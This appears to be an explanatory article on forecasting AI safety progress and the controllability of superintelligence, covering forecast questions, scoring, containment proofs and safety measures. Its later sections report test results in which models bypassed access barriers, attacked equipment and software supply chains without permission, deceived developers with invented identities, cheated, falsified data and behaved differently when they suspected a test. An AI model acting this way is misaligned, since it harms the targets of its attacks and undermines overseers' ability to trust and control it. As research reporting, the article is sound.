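# Forecasting progress on AI safety and whether superintelligence can be controlled

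## What is being forecast, and the ideas the forecast needs

Forecasts of progress on AI safety estimate, usually as probabilities, whether people will be able to keep advanced AI systems doing what they want, and when the methods for it will be ready. The hardest case is superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built one, but *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes human-level AI as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations, and stronger systems could follow. So people have to make decisions about superintelligence before they have any experience of it. A developer has to decide which safeguards to have ready for a model it hasn't trained yet. A government has to decide whether it can safely wait for better evidence before it regulates,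 and a funder has to decide whether to back research that may take ten years to produce useful results.

### Superintelligence, alignment, control and oversight

Definitions of superintelligence differ in how capable a system must be. Genewein and colleagues use artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Their superintelligence is a system that outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. *AI safety and timelines*, an April 2022 essay built on forecasts from the online platform Metaculus, cites a question with a lower threshold, the first system that does any task as well as or better than the best human of 2021. The choice of threshold matters for control because a team of specialists might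 well be able to check the work of a system that only outperforms each of them separately. No team could do the work of a system above the higher threshold, and whether a team could still check that work is an open question.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system aims at what its developers or users intend. Control is people's ability to direct, correct or stop an AI system, whatever it aims at. Either can exist without the other. Suppose an aligned system schedules a country's power plants, aiming at exactly what its operators intend, a steady supply at low cost. Over the years it has spread to so many machines, and so much has come to depend on it, that nobody can switch it off or overrule it. If the operators change their minds, or turn out to have misjudged its aims, they have no way to correct it.

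A coding agent that aims only to make its tests pass, and will cheat to do it, is misaligned. It is still under control if it runs on a sealed machine without a network connection, an engineer reads every change before it goes anywhere, and she can end the run whenever she likes. Her reading is a form of oversight, the checking of an AI system's work by people or by other AI systems. Her control lasts only as long as she can recognise a cheat, which is the main reason to doubt that such arrangements carry over to superintelligence. *AI safety and timelines* starts from the pessimistic assumption that methods that merely constrain a system might suffice at low levels of intelligence but are probably unsafe in the long run.

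Many writers don't distinguish between the terms. The "control problem" in Metaculus questions covers both aligning a system and limiting what it can do, so a solution of either kind would count.

### How a probability forecast works

A probability forecast gives an event a number between 0 and 1, and nobody can judge it without a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether the event happened. Applying that rule is the forecast's resolution. The rule also determines what the number means. In April 2022 the Metaculus community gave a 10% chance that the control problem would be solved before the first AGI. A solution that came after AGI but before superintelligence would have counted as a "no". The other 90% was therefore no forecast that people would fail to control superintelligence, though it is easy to read it that way. (In practice the essay's author saw little room between the two readings,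 because forecasters then expected superintelligence about six months after AGI.)

The related Metaculus question *Will the control problem be solved* has an earlier deadline, the creation of "weak" AGI, which has to meet an easier standard of generality. In November 2025 the forecasts had a median of 1% and a mean of 4.5%. The mean is higher because a minority of forecasters gave much larger numbers. Because the two questions have different deadlines, the drop from 10% to 1% doesn't show that forecasters became more pessimistic.

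The Brier score is a common way to grade such forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if the event happens and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question. A forecaster's record is her average score over many questions.

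Squaring the difference gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If an event has probability p and the forecaster says q, her expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term is due to chance, and she can't reduce it, but the second falls to zero when she says exactly p. For events that happen one time in ten, a forecaster who says 10% will average 0.09, and an overconfident one who says 1% will average 0.0981. It takes about 180 independent questions for that gap to reach two standard errors. On a single question that resolves "no", the overconfident forecaster scores better, with 0.0001 against 0.01. This is a problem for AI safety, where many of the important questions are about events that most forecasters think unlikely, and there are few such questions to average over.

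Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of past cases, called the reference class. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outside testers broke the safeguards of 18 of the last 20 AI models within a week of release. The base rate is 90%, which is a sensible first guess for the next model. But if testers broke only three of the last five models from that model's developer within a week, the base rate in this narrower class is 60%. Both figures are correct, so the forecaster has to argue for one class over the other, and that choice can affect the forecast more than the counting does.

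A conditional forecast is the probability of one event on the assumption that another occurs. *AI safety and timelines* multiplied three Metaculus forecasts to estimate the chance of extinction or near-extinction by AI this century. The forecasts were a 30% chance of a catastrophe that cuts the human population by at least a tenth within five years, a 20% chance that AI would be the cause if such a catastrophe occurred, and a 67% chance that an AI catastrophe, if it occurred, would cut the population by at least 95%. The product is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.67, or about 4%. A reader who quoted the 67% without its condition would overstate the risk about seventeenfold. Conditional questions also go unscored if the condition isn't met. For example, the same essay reports a 41% chance that a superintelligence, once created, would not lead to a good future, but that question will have no answer if nobody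 creates one before 2300.

### Why forecasts of safety lag behind forecasts of capability

In the summer of 2022, fourteen people met in London to discuss AI safety, and all of them wrote their dates for AGI on a whiteboard. Very few had ever estimated when alignment would be solved. Those few ended up around 2037, and that guess was later used to calculate whether alignment or AGI would come first. Questions about when AGI will arrive still attract more forecasters than questions about control. Two Metaculus questions on AGI's arrival have drawn about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters, while the one on whether the control problem will be solved before weak AGI had 212.

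One reason is that forecasters of capability have trends to extrapolate. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by how long a human expert needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single index. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve that converts an index value into an expected score, so it can compare models even over periods long enough for older benchmarks to max out. According to Epoch AI, the highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before they answer. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* notes that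 METR's chart is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, and other researchers build their own forecasts on it.

A forecaster can use such a series to make numerical forecasts and check them later. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a forecast she made that January. The longest measured 50% horizon was then about five hours, and at a little under two doublings a year it would have reached somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She forecast a higher median of 24 hours because recent doublings might have been faster, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Within two months, a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, and she concluded that her forecast was much too conservative. That measurement was also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, wider than the range she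 had forecast.

As of November 2026, the best systems do some things that no person could, but they still fall short as employees and don't meet either definition of superintelligence above. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports Anthropic's claim that its new model Claude Fable 5.2 directed more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced an operating system that boots on a laptop. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the top two on Epoch's index, on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks alone, up from 23% in March.

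People disagree about how to read the capability series. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from company data that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and that estimates based on benchmarks are too high by factors of 41 and 33. Part of the contrast with OpenAI's 46% comes from the higher success rate required, since a model that finishes half of its three-hour tasks may need much shorter ones to finish 80%. But this cannot fully explain the gap between the company data and the benchmarks, because Naam compares both at 80% success. However, there is also evidence that progress has sped up. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a METR investigation of Anthropic which found capabilities advancing at roughly twice their rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from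 about 1.3 to 3 times.

The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by METR staff (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concedes that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's researchers judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is a large part of safety research, so a forecaster who expects AI to speed up that research shouldn't assume it will help as much as it does with code.

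These series have faults, but they measure what systems can do, whereas the safety indicators in *AI safety and timelines* measured effort. The essay used a count of safety papers, 560 in the year to January 2022, and the grants of one large funder, Open Philanthropy. It warned against treating the paper count as a measure of progress, because some research is never published and the keywords that define the field change over time. OpenAI's documented workweeks on safety and alignment, also a measure of effort, rose by 77% from January to September 2026.

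Effort is useful for forecasting if we know how much progress it produces. For capability, Genewein and colleagues can estimate progress from growth in inputs. They multiply yearly gains in hardware (1.5 times), investment (2.5 times) and algorithms (3 times) and round down to a tenfold yearly rise in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra machines. Scaling laws then relate compute to performance, at least over a limited range. For safety, no established law relates papers or workweeks to people's ability to control a system. Researchers have many separate safety tests, but none has the standing of Epoch's index or METR's horizons.

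More money and more forecasters would help, though probably not enough. Solving a hard problem shows that a model can solve it, unless the answer leaked into its training. But good behaviour in a test shows only how the model behaved in that test, while forecasters want to know how it, or a much stronger successor, will behave when the stakes are real and nobody is checking.

### Three recurring difficulties

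Forecasters can count past engineering projects, or cases in which a weaker party governed a stronger one, but none of these cases involved a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe two ways to reduce the uncertainty. The first is to extrapolate from today's systems, though superintelligence may be very different from them. The second is to reason downward from AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that does as well as possible on average across all computable tasks. No computer can run AIXI, but it sets limits on how efficiently any system could learn. Because these limits concern only ability, forecasters can't use them to tell what a system near them would aim at or whether people could stop it.

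Some AI models may be able to tell when they are being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result. Good behaviour in tests would then be weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere. If stronger models are better at recognising tests, this evidence gets weaker as the forecast becomes more important.

If AI causes human extinction, no one will be left to score the forecasts. Suppose that one person gives extinction by AI a 50% chance and another gives it 0%. If humanity survives, their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0, so the person who said 0% gets the better score in every future where anyone can compare them, however large the risk really was. The Brier score rewards honesty only when someone can record the result either way, so that incentive disappears here. Forecasters of catastrophe have to earn trust on questions about smaller failures and nearer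 dates, and it is uncertain how far skill on those questions carries over.

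## Turning "can superintelligence be controlled?" into questions with answers

People who ask whether superintelligence can be controlled may mean at least four things. The first is whether any method could work, even in principle. The second is whether existing methods, or modest improvements on them, would be enough. The third is whether a method will be ready in time, since one that arrives ten years after the first superintelligence may be no use. The fourth is how others could tell whether a developer that claims to have succeeded is right.

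The answer can be yes to one of these questions and no to another. Control might be possible in principle but need fifty years of research when superintelligence is only ten years away. Or a developer might have a method that works but be unable to tell it from one that fails in its second year. If a forecaster gives one number for all of this, readers can't see which part she doubts, so they can't tell what evidence should change her mind.

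### Is control possible in principle?

A proof that superintelligence cannot be controlled would settle the question. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) claims to prove something close to this, that "total containment" is impossible because of limits on what any computer can calculate. The proof is short enough to give in full.

It starts from the halting problem. Some programs finish and others run forever, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can correctly tell which will happen for every program and input. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code, then loops forever if the procedure predicts it will stop, and stops otherwise. The procedure would be wrong about this program whatever it predicted.

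Alfonseca and colleagues model a superintelligence as a program R that takes in the state of the world, D, and acts on the world. They then suppose that someone has a perfect harm-checker, which always finishes and always determines correctly whether running R on D would harm people. The contradiction takes five steps:

1. Take any program T and any input I. The aim is to find out whether T halts on I.
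2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which runs T on I in isolation from the outside world. If that run ever finishes, HaltHarm starts a routine that harms people.
3. Since T runs in isolation, it can't harm anyone itself. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T halts, and only then.
4. Apply the harm-checker to HaltHarm. "Harmful" means that T halts, and "harmless" means that it runs forever.
5. The harm-checker has now solved the halting problem for every T and I. Turing showed that this is impossible, so there can be no such harm-checker.

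The step from programs in general to superintelligence rests on the assumptions that a superintelligence could simulate any program on any input and that at least one harmful routine is available to it. Checking the superintelligence would then mean checking every program it might run.

They also use Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, that no general procedure can decide whether what a program does has a given property, if some programs have that property and others don't. Being superintelligent is one such property, so they conclude that people might not even know when a superintelligence had arrived.

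Critics accept the proof but dispute what follows from it. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, points out that developers only have to judge the program they built, and they can build it to be easier to check. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no single procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

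Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to show how hard containment would be, but the example also supports their critics. A busy beaver is the machine that writes the most symbols before halting, among all simple computing machines with a given number of internal states. No general procedure can identify busy beavers. When Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) circulated a first version of their paper, the best known five-state machine ran for 47,176,870 steps, and nobody could prove whether about 40 others ever halted. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the remaining cases and proved that no five-state machine runs for longer before halting. So people can solve particular cases of an undecidable problem. But the work took decades, the record for six states was already above 10<sup>36534</sup> steps in 2016, and all these machines are far simpler than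 any AI system in use.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the reply about particular programs. Formal verification, or mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, works only for restricted programs and inputs, such as those in train scheduling. They argue that a superintelligence has to be unrestricted to help with epidemics or climate change. CSER disagrees, arguing that the problems people want solved aren't arbitrary and that a system could be designed never to run arbitrary subroutines. Both have a point. A superintelligence that writes and runs its own software, as coding agents already do, would give its keepers programs that are close to arbitrary, but they could still refuse to run any they couldn't check.

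That refusal wouldn't count as containment in the sense of the proof. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". A checker could search for a proof of safety for one hour, approve the program if it finds one and reject it otherwise. It would never approve a harmful program, provided that its definition of harm is right. It would fall short of containment only because it would also reject some harmless programs. So the theorem rules out a checker that makes no mistakes, but people can still have one whose only mistakes are false alarms.

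They can also settle for bounding the risk instead of proving that there is none. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves accept approximate solutions, whose error rate can at best be made arbitrarily small but never zero. No one requires aircraft or reactors to be free of risk. If a developer could show that its chance of losing control was below one in a million a year, most people would say it had control.

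These replies don't make control easy. A superintelligence's most valuable proposals could be the ones people can't verify. A cautious checker would block those, so the superintelligence's owners would have a strong incentive to bypass the checker. A proof of safety also needs a formal definition of harm to people that covers the whole state of the world. Alfonseca and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that such a definition exists, but nobody has one. CSER also warns that complex programs can have unintended consequences, which it calls "a great potential source of risk".

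Yampolskiy's *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues more broadly, using arguments and evidence from several fields, that people cannot fully control advanced AI. It adds that nobody has formally established that controlling it is possible at all. Alfonseca and colleagues quote his 2012 advice that an AI should never leave its confinement "regardless of circumstances".

Much depends on the word "fully". Alfonseca believes that full control is impossible even for human-level AI, and asks whether anyone could control a human being in all circumstances (Yuan, 2021). Nobody could, but prisons hold most of their inmates and banks lose little money to their own clerks, so partial control is clearly worth having. However, it works on people because guards and auditors are about as clever as the people they watch, and nobody would be as clever as a superintelligence.

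The theorem alone should hardly change a forecast. It applies to every general-purpose computer and would be true whether controlling a superintelligence was easy or hopeless, so it can't favour either possibility. In their 2016 version, Alfonseca and colleagues noted that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee and are confident "for all practical purposes" that none will start a war. They didn't think this confidence obviously carries over to superintelligence, but they conceded that computability theory can't settle the matter.

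The one exception is a forecaster whose estimate partly depends on someone inventing a universal harm-checker. If that possibility accounts for 5 points of the 30% chance she gives control, she should lower her estimate to about 25%.

Yampolskiy's point that nobody has shown superintelligence to be controllable is weak evidence that it isn't, because proofs about complex machines are rare even when the machines are safe. As an invented example, if the chance of having no proof by now is 95% if control is possible and 100% if it isn't, a forecaster who starts with a 30% probability that control is possible ends at 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.7), or about 29%. His evidence that particular methods fail could change her forecast much more, but it bears on whether known methods would work, so she should use it to answer that question.

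### Would known methods be enough?

Nobody can try today's methods on a superintelligence, so question-writers often rely on the opinions of people who know the methods well. In Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029 will consider alignment* (2025), forecasters predict what share of the experts will call the alignment techniques of that time sufficient. The answer is due in January 2030.

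The median forecast on Metaculus has swung widely. It was 23.6% when the question opened in January 2025, with 14 forecasters. It rose to 30.6% in July and 40.6% in September, with 35 forecasters, then fell to 19.8% by June 2026, with 37 forecasters. In a group this small, a handful of revised forecasts can move the median by ten or twenty points, so the latest figure is poor evidence that informed opinion changed. Forecasters also disagreed widely in September, when the middle half of forecasts ran from 21.9% to 54.8%.

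The 40.6% figure is the predicted share of experts who will say yes, not the chance that alignment will be sufficient by 2029. To convert it into the probability of an event, we need a threshold, and the probability depends heavily on the threshold we choose. If the event is "more than half of the experts say yes", the September forecast implies a chance of about one in three, assuming the forecast is spread evenly between its median and its upper quartile. For "at least 90% say yes", the chance would be far smaller.

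The word "sufficient" is also ambiguous. An expert in 2029 could consider the techniques sufficient for the systems then on sale but hopeless against superintelligence. Unless the survey specifies which systems the question covers, two experts with identical views may give opposite answers.

### Would a solution come in time?

One person could consistently hold both the 1% forecast on Metaculus question 6509 and the 40.6% forecast. The 1% is the probability that the control problem will be solved before "weak" AGI. The 40.6% is the share of experts expected to find the techniques of 2029 sufficient, whether or not AGI has arrived by then, and techniques can be sufficient for some purpose long before anyone would call the control problem solved.

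This question counts a solution that comes after weak AGI as a "no", even if it comes before superintelligence. In April 2022, forecasters expected a gap of about six months between the two. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus expected 32.8 months between weak AGI and the first superintelligence, and the middle half of their forecast ran from about 9 months to 135. We can infer less about superintelligence from a "no" when forecasters expect a longer gap.

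The 10% forecast of April 2022 seems to belong to the same question, rather than a separate one with a later deadline, because the essay that quoted it on Metaculus links to question 6509. If so, the forecast on a single question fell from 10% to 1%. Forecasters may have lost confidence in safety research, or they may simply have noticed that the deadline was several years closer and there was still no solution.

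Forecasters can also estimate the risk conditional on when AGI arrives. In October 2025, the forecasts on Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend* (2022) put the risk of an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects) at 50% if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2029, 28% for the 2030s, 16% for 2040 to 2059 and 15% for the rest of the century. If these forecasts are about right, delaying AGI from the late 2020s to the 2040s could reduce the risk a lot, and delaying it further would reduce it very little. But the drop from 50% to 16% isn't simply the effect of twenty more years of research, because a world in which AGI takes until 2050 probably differs in other ways too. For example, AI may have turned out to be harder to build, or governments may have stepped in.

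### Would anyone know?

Questions about announcements are popular because anyone can settle them by reading what a developer has published. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* is about aligning superintelligence and has a deadline of the end of June 2027. It stood at 1% in June 2026, with 218 forecasters. Neither answer would prove whether superintelligence can be controlled. OpenAI could announce success and be mistaken, another developer could solve the problem first, or a method could work without anyone being sure that it does.

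Questions about organisations have the same advantage but are even less directly related to control. In September 2025 forecasters gave a 64% chance that some leading AI lab would have no internal safety team in 2026, and the question has since resolved "yes". Forecasters can learn from this result about safety, but it provides little evidence about whether people could stop a superintelligence.

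A question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, comes closer to the issue of control. *Will AGI create a consensus among experts*, which stood at 35%, is about whether leading researchers and leading AIs will agree on a clear plan for keeping further development safe. It resolves a year after a linked Metaculus question on AGI, or not at all if there is no AGI by 2050. Its creator plans to decide the result mainly by giving a fixed prompt to three leading AI systems, which helpfully leaves less room for the creator's own wishes. But if those systems were misaligned, they might have reasons to call the plan safe, so the question would be most likely to resolve wrongly in the case that matters most.

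A precise rule can also be too easy to satisfy. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a very small market on whether the first system to meet Metaculus' criteria for general AI will really be AGI. Traders gave a 76% chance that the criteria are too weak. The author will settle the market by whether he feels comfortable calling the system AGI, a vaguer test that may be closer to what the Metaculus question is meant to measure.

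### Letting people decide

When no measurement or public record can settle a question, question-writers can name people to settle it, most simply a single judge. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a tournament in which superforecasters (people selected for their unusually accurate past forecasts) and subject experts argued over their estimates in teams. One question was when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. By the end of the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' median estimates had shrunk by 42%, while the experts' spread had roughly tripled. On a question about the date of "advanced AI", the experts' spread grew by only 35%. A few extreme answers may have caused the difference. Forecasters may also have disagreed more on the Bostrom question because they had to predict both the technology and his standards for it.

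A panel with a threshold depends less on any one person. A 2022 proposal was to have 15 experts decide, which is rather few. Suppose that 40% of the experts in a field think the control problem is solved, and the organisers draw 15 at random. There is a 21% chance that at least eight of them say yes, in which case the panel would report a majority that doesn't exist. With 100 experts, the chance of a false majority falls below 2%. A higher threshold makes this error less likely but the opposite one more likely. If 80% of the field thinks the problem is solved and the rule requires 12 votes out of 15, the panel will reach 12 only about 65% of the time.

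The panel's membership probably matters more than its size. Even experts are often sceptical of research on catastrophic risk, and Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about their familiarity with safety concepts and their objections to safety arguments. Machine-learning researchers who have never worked on alignment might say superintelligence can be controlled because they never saw much of a problem. Alignment researchers know the methods better, but people who think a problem is hard are more likely to make a career of it. Either group could be right, so the membership has to be public before anyone forecasts, to keep an organiser from choosing the panel to get a particular answer.

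The forecaster Nuño Sempere published *AI safety forecasting questions*, a long list commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy. Many of the questions depend on a "resolution council", a group that gives its best estimate when no outside source can settle the matter. One question is how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models between 2024 and 2040. China probably won't publish the figure, so the council would have to research it and make a good-faith guess. Another question, suitable for a forecasting tournament, is how many working hours people will spend overseeing AI models in a given year.

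A council like this works when there is a fact to find and the council can get closer to it than the forecasters could years earlier. It doesn't work for one item on the list, in which forecasters estimate how much risk of extinction or permanent takeover comes from the first training run ten times the size of GPT-4's, or a hundred times, and so on. According to the notes to the list, letting a council settle this would partly defeat the purpose, since the council wouldn't necessarily know more than the forecasters. Their forecasts would then be scored against another forecast.

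Metaculus uses a council for a narrower purpose, to rule on ambiguous or disputed resolutions, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus resolution council*. That council steps in when a rule has turned out badly, whereas Sempere's would replace the rule from the start.

Some question-writers avoid judges by asking only about public events. Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* is a good model because forecasters who disagree about the probability can still agree on what would count. It resolves "yes" if credible sources report that developers tried to disable or destroy one of their own AI systems after it showed power-seeking behaviour. The system must have cost at least $5 million to develop, which excludes toys and student projects. Qualifying behaviours are listed in the rule and include taking control of a bank account or requisitioning a large amount of computing power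 without permission.

A single question of this kind covers only a small part of the problem, so forecasters sometimes combine several into an index. When a question may never resolve, forecasters can be scored without an outcome, but the scoring methods need separate justification.

### Rewriting a bad question

People often ask questions like this one, in which almost every phrase needs revision: "Will AI safety be solved in time? Resolves yes if experts agree that advanced AI is under control before superintelligence arrives."

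| Original wording | What goes wrong | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "Will AI safety be solved" | Safety covers everything from biased hiring software to extinction, and "solved" has no stated standard. | Could a developer stop or correct the system, even if it resisted, with less than a 1% chance of failing in the first year? |
| "advanced AI" | A chatbot already on sale might qualify. | A system that outperforms teams of specialists at nearly all intellectual work |
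| "is under control" | This could rest on methods that someone merely expects to work. | Using only methods that somebody has demonstrated to the panel |
| "before superintelligence arrives" | People may dispute the date for years, or it may never come. | On January 15, 2030, whether or not such a system exists |
| "experts" | Anyone can choose the experts afterwards. | Sixty people named before forecasting opens: 30 who have published on alignment or control, 15 security engineers, and 15 machine-learning researchers from outside safety |
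| "agree" | Agreement might mean a bare majority or near-unanimity. | At least 40 of the 60 vote yes by secret ballot, and an abstention doesn't count as a yes |
| (nothing) | The panel may fall apart before it votes. | If fewer than 45 members vote, the organisers annul the question |

The full question is now: "On January 15, 2030, will at least 40 of 60 named panel members judge that a developer, using only methods already demonstrated to the panel, could stop or correct a system that outperforms teams of specialists at nearly all intellectual work, even if it resisted, with less than a 1% chance of failing in the first year?" The rules on membership, abstentions and annulment go underneath. The wording is awkward, but any two people who read it will be forecasting the same event.

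The rewritten question has a fixed date, so it no longer covers whether a solution will come in time. A forecaster who cares about that also needs to forecast when such a system will exist. The 1% limit is a choice, and a much stricter limit would be reasonable for a system that could kill everyone.

The panel can also be wrong, so the probability that it votes "yes" can differ from the probability that control would work. Suppose a forecaster gives a "yes" vote a 10% chance. She thinks control would work 80% of the time after a "yes" and 20% of the time after a "no", because the panel may be too strict or the decisive evidence may come later. Her probability that control would work is then 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 26%, and 18 of those percentage points come from cases where the panel votes "no".

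## Measures of safety and what they show so far

Until a panel votes in 2030, forecasters can use three kinds of measure. Measures of effort count what goes into safety work, such as staff, money and papers. Measures of practice cover what developers promise and do, such as whether they let outsiders test a model before release. Measures of outcome cover how AI systems behave and how well people can catch or stop them when they misbehave.

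### Why outcomes should count most

Effort on AI safety often rises whether or not safety is improving. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, announced the first 60 grants of its Alignment Project, whose total funding had reached £27 million. Funders might give more because the research is going well, or because they are worried that it isn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that funding would have grown this much in 90% of the futures where control is on track and in 85% of those where it isn't. A forecaster who thought there was a 30% chance that control was on track should raise her estimate to about 31%. If she instead saw a test result that would occur in 60% of the futures where control is on track and 20% of those where it isn't, she should raise it to about 56%.

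The best-known measure of companies' safety practices is the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Independent experts give each company letter grades in areas such as risk assessment, governance and "existential safety", which includes the company's plans for controlling systems at or above human level. In the first edition, in December 2024, the best overall grade was Anthropic's C. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic again ranked first, with a C+, and no company got more than a D for existential safety. The institute cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33 between the two editions, so the move from C to C+ may not reflect any change at the company. A company can also raise its grade by publishing a good plan for a problem it doesn't know how to solve.

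Developers' practices still matter to a forecaster because they affect how much she can trust the outcome data. Most of those data exist only because a developer ran the tests or let someone else run them, and a developer that gives outside testers three days will learn less than one that gives them three months.

Outcomes deserve the most weight because they are closest to what a forecaster wants to predict, though even they are only measurable stand-ins for control of a superintelligence. There are four main kinds of outcomes.

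| Outcome measure | Unit | Publisher | Longest comparable series | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour in tests | Share of test runs or tasks | Developers, AISI | Three OpenAI models on each of two AISI tests | Mostly down on OpenAI's tests, flat or up on AISI's |
| Effort needed to defeat safeguards | Hours of expert work | AISI | Two generations of models | Up, so safer |
| Monitorability, or how far a model's written reasoning reveals what it is going to do | A score from 0 to 1 for the monitor | OpenAI | Two models, or three for a related measure | Down, so less safe |
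| Success at finding planted faults | Share of faults or teams | Developers, AISI | None | Unknown |

### Misbehaviour across model generations

Developers publish a safety document called a system card with each major model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that nearly all rates of misbehaviour were lower for Astra, released on September 3, than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. One test began just after the model had hit a barrier in an office task, such as an "access denied" message. Sol looked for a way round the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In another test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier route to the answer in equipment the models had no permission to attack. Sol attacked this equipment in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none.

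OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Each model took over for the last turn of the conversation, and an AI tool simulated the surrounding software's responses. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, which means actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged Sol 73 times and Astra 34 times. If we treat the flags as independent, Astra almost certainly improved on Sol, and the true reduction is probably between 30% and 69%. Astra did worse than Sol in one category, searching for passwords and other credentials.

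AISI got a very different result, published on September 28 as *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that the real target relies on. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

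AISI tested Astra before its release, with the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks switched off. It gave the model a difficult security challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the responses to everything Astra did, so it could not reach any real system. AISI based the scenario on real cases. In July 2026, agents in AISI's own cyber tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

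Astra often asked for permission before attacking. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even in runs where it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

The wording of the task made a large difference. OpenAI reports that Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was allowed, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when AISI ruled out internet use more explicitly. AISI's own post, published 25 days after OpenAI's card, gives 29.2% rather than 12%. It may have used a different set of runs or a different way of counting.

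OpenAI and AISI could both be right if Astra is better at obeying stated rules but takes more liberties in situations the rules don't cover. This can't be the whole explanation, because Astra also left the planted equipment alone in a test OpenAI designed to see whether a model would respect an unstated limit.

AISI's figure may also partly measure skill, because it counts only completed attacks. If GPT-5.5 and Astra were each willing to attack in 30% of runs, but GPT-5.5 always failed and Astra nearly always succeeded, the published rates would look much as they do. A forecaster would also need the rate of attempted attacks to separate willingness from skill. The distinction matters less for the danger itself, since a successful attack does the same damage whether greater willingness or greater skill led to it.

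AISI's other series shows no clear trend. It measures cheating, which AISI defines as taking a shortcut that is against the rules or outside the scope of the task. Every model AISI tested for this tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6% for three successive OpenAI models. The first rate comes from 475 runs. If the others come from about as many, differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview cheated less often, at 9.1% and 7.8%.

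Low rates are also less reassuring when a model treats a task as a possible test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But mentions of being evaluated appeared in 41.1% of Astra's samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way, because there was so much evaluation awareness and so little time for testing.

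### The effort needed to defeat safeguards

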